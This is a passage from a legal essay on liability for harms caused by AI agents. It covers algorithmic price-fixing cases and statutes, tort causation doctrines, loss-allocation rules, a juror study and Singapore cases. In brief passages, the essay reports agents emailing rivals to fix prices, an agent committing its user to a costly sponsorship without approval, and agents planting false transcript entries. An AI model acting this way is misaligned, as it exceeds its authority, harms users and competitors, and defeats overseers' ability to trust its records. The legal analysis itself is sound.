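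The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition even without an agreement. But in 1984 a federal appeals court stopped it from using this power against four makers of a petrol additive whose similar pricing practices had kept prices up. The court wanted evidence of anticompetitive intent, or at least of the absence of a legitimate business reason. The Commission could probably show neither against a seller whose agent simply maximises profit.

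Existing law can deal more easily with the emails in the vending test. If human managers had written them, they would be evidence of price fixing. Sol's betrayal would be no defence because, as the Third Circuit said, quoting an older case, "prices are fixed when they are agreed upon". Whether the law would attribute the agents' deal to their owners remains open. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm is responsible for an outside contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. Now that Andon Labs has published its results, a deployer that lets a pricing agent email competitors may find it hard to deny that it meets the last condition.

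### *Gibson v. Cendyn* and the Las Vegas hotels

No court seems to have decided a case about separate pricing agents that coordinated on their own. The recent US cases concern competitors that all used the same company's software. Plaintiffs usually describe this as a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. The spokes must also have agreed with one another, and lawyers call that agreement the rim.

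Cendyn sells software that forecasts demand for hotel rooms and recommends what to charge. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, guests sued the company and several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. According to Mondaq, the guests made two claims. The first, a hub-and-spoke claim, was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its recommendations. The second was that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together pushed prices up. A judge in Nevada dismissed both claims, and the guests dropped the first on appeal.

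The remaining claim was based on the licences, which are agreements, but Section 1 also requires that an agreement restrain trade. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these licences did not. Buying the same product did not in itself stop the hotels from competing. Each hotel could reject the recommended prices, and the guests did not argue on appeal that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another.

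The guests asked the Supreme Court whether agreements between a pricing company and competing firms are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The court ended the case on 20 April 2026 by declining to hear it, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

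### *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* and the Atlantic City casinos

Guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City made more detailed allegations about data in a similar case over Cendyn's Rainmaker software. They allege that the software was connected to each hotel's booking system and continuously received its private prices and occupancy figures. It allegedly used all the hotels' data to recommend rates several times a day and uploaded those rates automatically. Only some hotel staff had permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn scored the hotels on how often they did so. The hotels allegedly accepted about 90% of the recommendations.

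Casino-hotels have an unusual reason to keep room prices low, because their guests also gamble. Yet according to the complaint, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by 22%. A Cendyn executive had also publicly advised hotels to avoid an "infamous 'race to the bottom'" when competition became fierce.

The alleged agreement was a shared commitment to set rates through Rainmaker, each hotel knowing that the others were doing the same. A federal judge in New Jersey found no agreement among the hotels and dismissed the case, partly because they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed. It focused on how the hotels used the software after 2017, not on when they first bought it, and held that the guests could not be expected to explain how a secret program worked before seeing the company's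 records. The court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission: if "a guy named Bob" may not collect competitors' confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, then an algorithm probably may not either.

Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* calls the Third Circuit's decision the first by an appeals court to squarely address what plaintiffs must allege in a hub-and-spoke case over pricing software. The decision does not directly conflict with *Gibson*, because the guests in that case had dropped the hub-and-spoke theory. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit sent the case back to the New Jersey court. The Third Circuit assumed the allegations were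 true, so the Atlantic City guests must still prove them.

The court's reasoning looks vulnerable where it says it could "think of no other explanation" for hotels keeping prices high than that each knew the others would not undercut it. Tacit coordination is another explanation. A program working only for one hotel might learn that competitors match every price cut, and would then recommend the same high rates. Hard Rock, one of the defendants, also showed no clear price trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. The court itself cites research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts of demand can make undercutting more tempting. The alleged pooling of private data is therefore the most important part of the complaint, because parallel prices alone do not connect the hotels in that way.

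The International Center for Law and Economics, which supported the defendants, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would also be breaking the law. The court answered that Rainmaker allegedly did much more, combining the hotels' private data and acting as a single decision-maker for most of the market. Separate agents that read only public prices are more like the petrol stations than Rainmaker.

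### The RealPage settlements

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that tenants filed lawsuits against the company and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022 and early 2023. The tenants alleged that landlords had given RealPage private data on their rents and followed its recommendations knowing that competitors were doing the same. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the main case continue, but he held that the rule of reason applied, so the tenants would have to prove harm to competition. Courts treat ordinary price fixing between competitors as illegal without such proof.

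The judge never had to decide whether there was an agreement. The settling defendants agreed to pay $359,925,000 and change their business practices, while denying any wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The money is for people who rented apartments priced with the software between October 2018 and November 2025. In a filing dated 15 October 2026, Strupp reports that the court has approved the settlements.

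The federal government brought its own case in North Carolina in 2024. In a court filing, the Justice Department (2025) described a "massive reservoir" of sensitive data from competing landlords, which it said had also helped RealPage shut out rival software companies. On 24 November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. According to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, the software could base live recommendations only on a landlord's own data and public information, and RealPage could train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage* adds that the settlement included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing and needed the court's approval.

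Other defendants have also settled. The Justice Department proposed a decree that would ban the landlord LivCor from exchanging sensitive data with competitors. The property manager Willow Bridge settled in July 2026, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*. In September, the District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million, as Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports.

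These settlements sensibly focus mainly on shared private data, but the agents in the experiments needed only their rivals' posted prices. If every landlord used a separate agent that read public listings, each could comply with the data limits proposed for RealPage and rents might still stay high.

### The California and New York laws

California amended its competition statute, the Cartwright Act, in October 2025. The amendment, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to any "common pricing algorithm". A California Legislature analysis defines this as any methodology that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the data can be public or private.

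Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* reproduces the two prohibitions in AB 325. The first bars anyone from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It adds little, because such a conspiracy was already illegal. The second bars anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price, which could matter to a landlord or hotel whose software supplier punishes it for overriding recommendations.

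AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible, and need not include facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action" (statute quoted in California Energy Commission, 2026). *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, describes the law as prohibiting the same conduct with a lower pleading standard. The lower standard would help plaintiffs such as the Atlantic City guests get access to a company's records, but they would still have to prove the conspiracy at trial.

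Suppose the two drink sellers are in California, use agents from different developers and share no data. Their agents use competitor data, because they read each other's posted prices. But the sellers don't use a common methodology, so AB 325 doesn't apply. If both agents ran on the same language model, a court might decide that the model was a methodology used by two persons. The customers would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. An agent that answers a price cut with its own cut pressures its competitor but doesn't force it to accept a price that a shared program recommended. AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it wouldn't establish an agreement between the sellers.

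New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processing it and recommending rents or lease terms. Running or licensing such software can count as facilitating an illegal agreement. Landlords also break the law if they knowingly or recklessly follow the software's recommendations when setting rents, so a tenant may not have to prove that landlords communicated with one another.

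Whether New York's law covers separate agents depends on what it means to collect information "from" two or more landlords. A landlord's agent that copies rents from public listings, analyses them and suggests a price seems to perform all three steps. On that reading, the law could apply to a landlord that shares no software or private data with anyone. It would also cover much ordinary market research, including a single landlord's program that recommends undercutting everyone else. A court might therefore prefer a narrower reading, in which the landlords themselves must supply the information to a shared service, and this would exclude separate agents.

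## Several companies' agents and one loss

Under tort law, which compensates people for wrongs such as negligence, a victim can sue several companies over a single loss if each was at fault and each caused the loss. The companies need not have agreed on anything or even known of one another. Competition law and the law of conspiracy, by contrast, both require some kind of agreement, which independent agents may never make.

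When many agents are involved, causation may be harder to prove than fault. A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act, which is known as but-for causation. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips called this requirement "a basic principle of the law of tort", but he described exceptions to it. Courts have needed exceptions in two situations that could easily arise among AI agents. Either one of several careless parties did the damage and nobody can tell which, or they all contributed but the damage would have happened even without any one of them.

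### When nobody can tell whose act did the damage

In November 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. A bird flew up between them, and both companions fired in Summers's direction from 75 yards away. One pellet struck his eye and another his lip. Both men used the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellet had hit the eye. Under the usual test Summers would have lost his case against both men, because neither was more likely than not to have fired that pellet.

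In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to two men who had both carelessly fired towards Summers. Each had to prove that his own shot had not caused the injury, and neither could. The court thought it unfair that both might escape liability because Summers could not prove which of them had hit him. It held them jointly and severally liable, which means that a claimant can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who may then try to recover the others' shares from them.

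The same reasoning could help a business whose files disappear while two companies' agents are working on them. If both companies had carelessly given their agents power to delete files, and neither had kept a usable record, each would have to prove that its agent did not delete them. But if only one company had been careless, the court could not use this rule against the other. In the original case, Summers had also sued everyone who could have shot him.

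Judith Sindell could not use the rule because her case did not meet that last condition. Her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and a generation later she could not show whose product her mother had taken. Only five companies were involved in her appeal, so it was quite possible that none of them had made the DES her mother took.

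In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California created a new rule by four votes to three. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken, each would have to pay a part of her loss equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took. A company with 10% of the market would pay 10% of each successful claim, so over many claims its payments would roughly match the harm its own product had done. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had no part in the plaintiff's injury.

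Market-share liability looks like a poor fit for AI agents. The pills were interchangeable, but two agents running on the same model can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on their instructions, permissions and safeguards. If the fault lies in the shared model, the victim already knows which developer to sue. The rule was fair to drug companies because, across many similar victims, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. But after a single break-in, a company that owned 10% of the agents would pay 10% of the loss whether or not its agents caused it.

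English judges dealt with a similar problem in cases about asbestos. The claimants in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002) had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after breathing asbestos dust in more than one job. Doctors could not say whether one fibre or many had triggered the disease, so no claimant could show which employer was responsible. The Court of Appeal rejected the claims. CMS's *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development* quotes the court's view that allowing them would mean "distorting the law to accommodate the exigencies of a very hard case". The House of Lords disagreed and held that it was enough for an employer to have wrongfully and materially increased the risk.

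How much each employer should pay took longer to settle. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords made liability under this rule several, meaning that each wrongdoer pays only its own share. InsureReinsure notes that Parliament restored joint and several liability in the Compensation Act of the same year. The employer in *Sienkiewicz* was therefore liable for the victim's whole loss, even though its dust had added only 18% to what she would have breathed from ordinary air.

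The Act covers only mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a lung cancer case, the Court of Appeal upheld an award that made each employer pay only in proportion to the risk it had added. If a court extended *Fairchild* to AI agents without new legislation, it would probably divide liability the same way. A victim could then recover something from each careless company, but would bear the share of any company that had disappeared or run out of money.

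### Liability for acting together

US tort law can also make one person liable for a harm that another person directly caused. The usual statement of this rule is section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US case law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. Under it, a person is liable for harm from someone else's wrongful conduct if the person:

- (a) acts wrongfully in concert with the other or under a common design;
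- (b) knows that the other's conduct is a breach of duty and gives substantial assistance or encouragement; or
- (c) gives substantial assistance in producing a wrongful result, and their own conduct, considered separately, breaches a duty to the victim.

In one of the Restatement's examples, two members of a hunting party shoot across a public road at an animal, in each other's presence. One hits the animal, the other hits a traveller, and both are liable to the traveller. Courts have also held people liable for taking part in a street race when another driver caused an injury.

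Sindell also made this argument, alleging that the drug companies had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The Supreme Court of California found only "parallel or imitative conduct", which is common in any industry, and worried that a looser rule would make almost every manufacturer liable for its competitors' defects. By the same logic, two developers that use similar safety tests are not acting in concert, and neither are two deployers whose agents happen to react to the same event in the same way.

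Agents that exchange messages do more than imitate each other. Suppose one company's agent posts a stolen password on a public forum, and a second company's agent uses it to enter a hospital's records. Paragraph (a) does not apply because the companies had no common design, and paragraph (b) does not apply because the first company did not know what the second company's agent would do. Paragraph (c) is a better option for the hospital because it does not mention knowledge. The hospital could argue that the first company was careless to let an unmonitored agent post passwords in public, and that the password was substantial help.

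However, section 876 requires wrongful conduct by "another", and an agent is not a legal person, so the hospital would have to show that the second company was itself at fault, perhaps for failing to restrict its agent. If that company had taken every reasonable precaution, it would have committed no wrong that the first company could have assisted. The hospital could still sue the first company for its own negligence, but would then have to prove causation under the ordinary rules.

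### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges who clarify how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI systems. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026). The Taskforce broadly concludes that contract and negligence law can deal with most of these harms without new legislation.

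The statement rules out vicarious liability for an AI's own conduct, because an AI is not a legal person. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI carelessly. The Taskforce also does not think that an AI's independence usually protects its owner from liability. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the Taskforce compares an AI to a child, whose deliberate act does not usually break the chain of causation between a careless adult and the harm.

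Some defendants have a non-delegable duty, so they remain liable even if they give the work to someone else. In the Taskforce's example, a National Health Service hospital trust buys a diagnostic tool, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, but under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 it may claim a contribution, which is a payment from someone else liable for the same damage.

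This duty could help a patient whose scan passes through several companies' agents, because the patient could sue the hospital without finding out which agent made the mistake. But such duties are rare. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) mentions prisons, care homes and schools as other places where they may arise, and describes the duty as covering harm from a contractor's negligence. If two agents interact badly and nobody was negligent, the hospital might argue that it is not liable.

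According to the statement, a court may also read the claimant's evidence sympathetically and the developer's critically if the developer should have recorded what went into its system and did not. Experiments, such as running the system again with different inputs, can sometimes supply the missing evidence. The Taskforce suggests that *Fairchild* might help claimants where an AI's opacity makes it impossible to show what would otherwise have happened. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that courts have so far applied *Fairchild* only to personal injury, so it is an uncertain basis for a claim over lost money or data.

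The Taskforce generally considers existing law sufficient, but it is less confident about groups of agents. According to A&O Shearman, it accepts that systems of several agents can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways, and that courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further.

### Material contribution and the two waste plants

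The part of the statement most relevant to groups of agents is its new discussion of material contribution, which means playing a more than trivial part in causing a harm. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) stresses that this is separate from *Fairchild*, where each employer had only increased a risk and might not have caused any harm. In a material contribution case, the court knows that every defendant contributed to the damage, but no single contribution was a but-for cause.

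English courts have used material contribution mainly in industrial disease and medical negligence cases, but the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it should not apply to AI. Mishcon de Reya explains that the doctrine applies only if each contributor breached a duty of care. Mandagere adds that it applies only if the damage would not have happened without the wrongdoers' combined conduct.

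The Taskforce gives the example of two waste plants on a river, one that employs only people and one that uses an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount of waste, and together they raise the pollution above a threshold. The example shows that it makes no difference whether a person or a program released the waste.

As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise it, though, the example may not need the special rule. If neither plant released enough waste to cross the threshold alone, removing either would have kept the river below it, so each was an ordinary but-for cause. The special rule is necessary only if each plant released enough by itself, or if there are more than two plants. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), an insurance case, the UK Supreme Court gave the clearer example of 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough.

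### Five companies and one overloaded service

Suppose five companies' agents query the same online timetable at once. Each company's agents send 30 units of traffic, 150 in all, and the service fails above 100. If any one company had sent nothing, the service would still have received 120 units and failed. No company's agents were therefore a but-for cause of the failure, and under the ordinary test the service's owner would lose against all five.

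Suppose also that all five companies were careless. Each released an agent that repeated failed requests endlessly, a fault that basic testing would have revealed, and a careful company's agent would have sent nothing. The service would not have failed without the careless traffic, so the companies' combined conduct was a but-for cause. Each company sent a fifth of that traffic, which is clearly more than trivial, so each made a material contribution. Because the breakdown was a single event that a court cannot sensibly divide, each company would probably be liable for all of it and could then claim contributions from the others.

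The result changes if some of the companies were careful and had good reason to send their 30 units:

| Careless companies | Traffic without them | Would the service have failed anyway? | Are the careless companies liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 60 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 90 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 120 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 150 | Yes | There are none |

If two companies are careless, removing either one would still leave 120 units, enough to overload the service, but removing both would leave only 90, which it could handle. Both are liable because the overload would not have happened without the two of them. If only one company is careless, it is not liable, because the four careful companies would have overloaded the service without it. Some people will find this odd, since it behaved no better than a company that has to pay.

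If sending 30 units breached no duty, perhaps because the service had invited each customer to send up to 40, nobody is liable. Material contribution relaxes the test for causation, but the claimant must still prove that each defendant did something wrong, and five reasonable acts do not become negligent because their total is harmful. The owner's best reply would be that a reasonable company would have foreseen that other agents would respond to the same event and would have slowed its own down. That argument is more plausible if the companies had seen similar failures before.

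Even if the companies were careless, the owner faces two other obstacles. If it lost only income, courts may decide that the companies owed it no duty, as they often do with purely financial losses. The companies could also argue that the owner was careless not to limit how much traffic it accepted. If a court agreed, it could reduce the owner's damages for contributory negligence.

### Dividing a $1,000,000 loss

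When several companies are liable, the rule for dividing the loss can matter as much as the finding of fault. Suppose three companies' agents together corrupt a customer's database, causing a $1,000,000 loss. A court finds company A 50% at fault, company B 30% and company C 20%. Company B is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $1,000,000 from either A or C. If A pays, it can recover $200,000 from C, and if C pays, it can recover $500,000 from A. Neither can recover B's $300,000, so the company the customer pursued normally bears it. Under several liability, A pays $500,000, C pays $200,000, and the customer recovers only $700,000. Some states use reallocation, in which the solvent companies share B's $300,000 in proportion to their fault, here 50 to 20.

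| Rule | A finally pays | C finally pays | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, customer pursues A | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, customer pursues C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Reallocation | $714,286 | $285,714 | $1,000,000 |

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several US courts and legislatures that reallocate in this way, including the legislatures of Connecticut, Illinois and Oregon. In one California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault had to pay 20% and 80% of the bill. A careless victim may also have to bear part of an insolvent party's share. In another California case, *Ambriz v. Kress*, a driver who was 20% at fault bore twice as much of that share as a defendant who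 was 10% at fault.

Reallocation seems the fairest of the three rules when the customer is blameless, because the customer recovers everything and the result does not depend on which company is sued. It may suit agents on the open internet especially well, where some owners will be individuals or small firms with little money, and others may be impossible to trace, which creates much the same problem.

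US states differ widely, but many impose joint and several liability only on a defendant whose fault reaches a set level, often 50% or 51%. In a state with a 51% threshold, none of the three companies would be jointly liable, and the customer would recover only $700,000 unless the state also reallocated the unpaid share. As more companies' agents contribute to a harm, any one company becomes less likely to reach the threshold.

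### Using agents' logs as evidence

Courts can divide fault only if they can find out what each company and agent did. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes relying on the interaction log, a timestamped record of a user's instructions and an agent's messages, actions and requests for approval. Yao uses section 876 and related rules about people working together to argue that tort law already has rules for shared activity. Yao also draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans fit together and they respond to each other. Yao does not think AI systems truly share plans with their users, but they behave as if they did, and users come to trust them as partners.

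A court would look at the particular step that caused harm and use the log to check four things:

- whether a person had set an overall goal;
- whether recorded steps connected that goal to the harmful one;
- whether the agent had permission for the step; and
- whether the step was high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and the agent took it without asking for confirmation.

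The answers determine which rules apply. If a person controlled the system closely, as with a calculator, ordinary product law applies. If a person set a goal and the agent chose how to reach it, Yao would treat the agent like an independent contractor, whose methods the client is generally not liable for. If a person followed an AI's advice, the rules on professional negligence would apply. Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where the agent abandoned the person's goal for one of its own, and compares it to an employee's "frolic", a departure from the job so complete that the employer is no longer liable. In those cases, the user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

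One of Yao's four cases concerns Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that, and paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend instead. Yao does not count this as drift, because the sponsorship served Heyneman's goal. But Heyneman had not approved the expense, so liability may fall on whoever built or supplied an agent that could make such a commitment without asking him.

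The comparison with independent contractors has a weakness. When a client is not liable for a human contractor's negligence, the victim can sue the contractor. An AI agent cannot be sued, so Yao has to move the liability to the developer or deployer, which the ordinary contractor rule does not do. The idea of drift is also hard to reconcile with section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which prevents anyone who used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A user who says that the agent went on a frolic is making a very similar argument. Excusing the user completely might also discourage companies from supervising their agents.

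Yao acknowledges several practical problems. The company most likely to be sued usually controls the log, so courts might have to presume against that company when records are missing or incomplete. Nobody has tested the approach against real judgments, and people may start approving every request without reading it. A log also does not help a victim collect compensation from a defendant who has no money.

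The most serious limitation for groups of agents is that all four cases concern a single AI system. Yao says only that the evidence will become more complicated when agents delegate to one another. Combined logs could show that one company's agent gave another company's agent the password or instruction it needed, which would support a claim under paragraph (c) of section 876. But each company would hold only its own part of the record, and after the Hugging Face intrusion METR found that agents had planted false entries in some of the transcripts. A claim under paragraph (b) requires proof of what the people at each company knew, and even a perfect log would show only what the agents did.

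### How jurors divide the blame

In US negligence cases, a jury usually decides each party's percentage of fault. The law does not let jurors assign a percentage to the AI itself, so Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the blame jurors would like to place on it. They recruited 199 people in the US through Prolific, an online research platform, and each person judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

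The participants first divided fault among the AI, its deployer, its user and the victim. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and answered once more, with a calculator showing the effect of each change.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. One of them gave the victim 10% of the fault, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. When the AI was no longer an option, this person gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%. The deployer's share fell even though it was the deployer's AI. For a $100,000 loss, a court that reduced the award by the victim's share of fault would award $75,000 instead of $90,000.

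The researchers call this "blame leakage". Assuming the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, they found leakage in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). That measure would also count a jury as leaking if it increased everyone else's share in proportion. When the researchers allowed for this, leakage remained in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

The lower figure is better evidence that jurors treat victims and users unfairly, because the higher one depends on the contested legal view that a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. US courts do sometimes add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the employee's 19% and the employer's 45% made 64%, which passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects the employer analogy for AI,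 and US courts have not clearly accepted it.

Telling participants about the financial consequences made little difference. The researchers tested joint and several liability and three other rules under which a small change in fault can have a large financial effect if it crosses a threshold. Across all four, participants were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only about rules without one. Participants who crossed it and explained why tended to give new reasons based on the facts and did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it would have to pay everyone's share, after assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the data safe.

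Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators should impose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause a single indivisible harm. Users often have less money than deployers, so shifting blame from the AI to the user may leave the victim with an unpaid judgment. The researchers think jurors would be unlikely to invent fault by a deployer just to make it pay. They also note that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability in negligence cases, make exceptions for some kinds of pollution, and that the EU already imposes joint and several liability for defective products. By contrast, a 2026 Colorado law on AI systems that influence important decisions divides liability in discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

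The experiment gives only modest support for this proposal. Participants read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. Only 68 answers tested joint and several liability. The estimated effect was 0.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −6.4 to 7.5, so a moderate bias against deployers remains possible. Each case also involved one AI and one deployer, so the results do not show how jurors would divide fault among five companies whose agents worked together.

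The proposal would not help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers, because joint and several liability does not restore what victims lose through their own share of fault. The researchers also accept that it could be costly for small AI companies. In their illustration, a defendant 1% at fault has to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because another defendant, 98% at fault, has much less money. When several companies' agents are involved, the first defendant could be a small firm whose agent had passed on a single message. If the other defendant could pay nothing, reallocation would reduce the firm's bill to $50,000, because the victim, who was also 1% at fault, would bear half of the other defendant's share.

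## Two Singapore studies of programs that did the unexpected

The rules for sharing a loss among several companies apply only if at least one of them was at fault. Fault is hard to establish when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its user expected. Singapore's highest court faced an early version of this problem in 2020, in a case about trading programs. In 2026, a Singapore regulator published a study of how the problem might arise with AI agents.

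### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided whether a cryptocurrency exchange could undo 13 trades that computer programs had made overnight. Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers could trade. One of its programs set these offers using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to update this program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. No error message appeared because the setting for such messages was off.

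Over the next six days the remaining orders dwindled. On 19 April, with few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the currency ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then came from B2C2, an English trading firm. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written its program to use a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether if it found too few market prices to work from. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

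Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because the exchange's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. If the other side didn't know but ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that side behaved unconscionably. These rules were awkward to apply because no person on either side knew about the trades when the programs made them.

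Four of the five judges examined what Boonen knew to decide whether the necessary knowledge existed. His program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and the judges could trace the price back to his decisions. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. They also considered what he learned between then and the trades. A trader who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it would therefore fail the test.

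The majority ruled against Quoine, finding that Boonen had not known of the mistake. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions, and he thought trades at that price were unlikely. To know of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

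Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen had more or less answered this in an email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else, so Mance saw no reason to let B2C2 keep the windfall. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority found his approach artificial, because the parties had chosen a way of trading in which nobody checked the price before a trade went through.

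### Why the programmer's knowledge is a poor test for AI agents

The majority's reasoning depends on somebody having chosen the price. Boonen typed in 10, and a court could ask him why. When an agent built on a language model bargains over a price, nobody has set the number in advance, and its developer may never have thought about that kind of deal. The developer could nearly always say truthfully that it knew nothing. The test would then favour whichever company used the less predictable agent.

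Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had raised a similar objection even to fixed programs. They argued that a company unaware of its own contracts can never know about the other side's mistakes. The majority replied that a programmer need only have had a type of mistake in mind, but this is little help when the programmer had no particular transaction in mind. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

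Mance's test suits agents better because it does not depend on how the program reached its decision, but it needs a clear benchmark. Any trader would recognise a price 250 times the market rate as an error, but not the 22% increase that pairs of agents reached in one of the pricing experiments. The test also makes contracts less certain, since their validity would depend on what a judge thinks is commercially reasonable. And it can only undo a contract, so it does not help someone outside the contract whose computers an agent has damaged.

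### Alice's agent and the midnight class

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) is a discussion paper from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and technology regulator. It reports the views of a working group of more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and industry, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The paper covers civil liability, with harm to strangers as its central example, and makes no specific policy recommendations.

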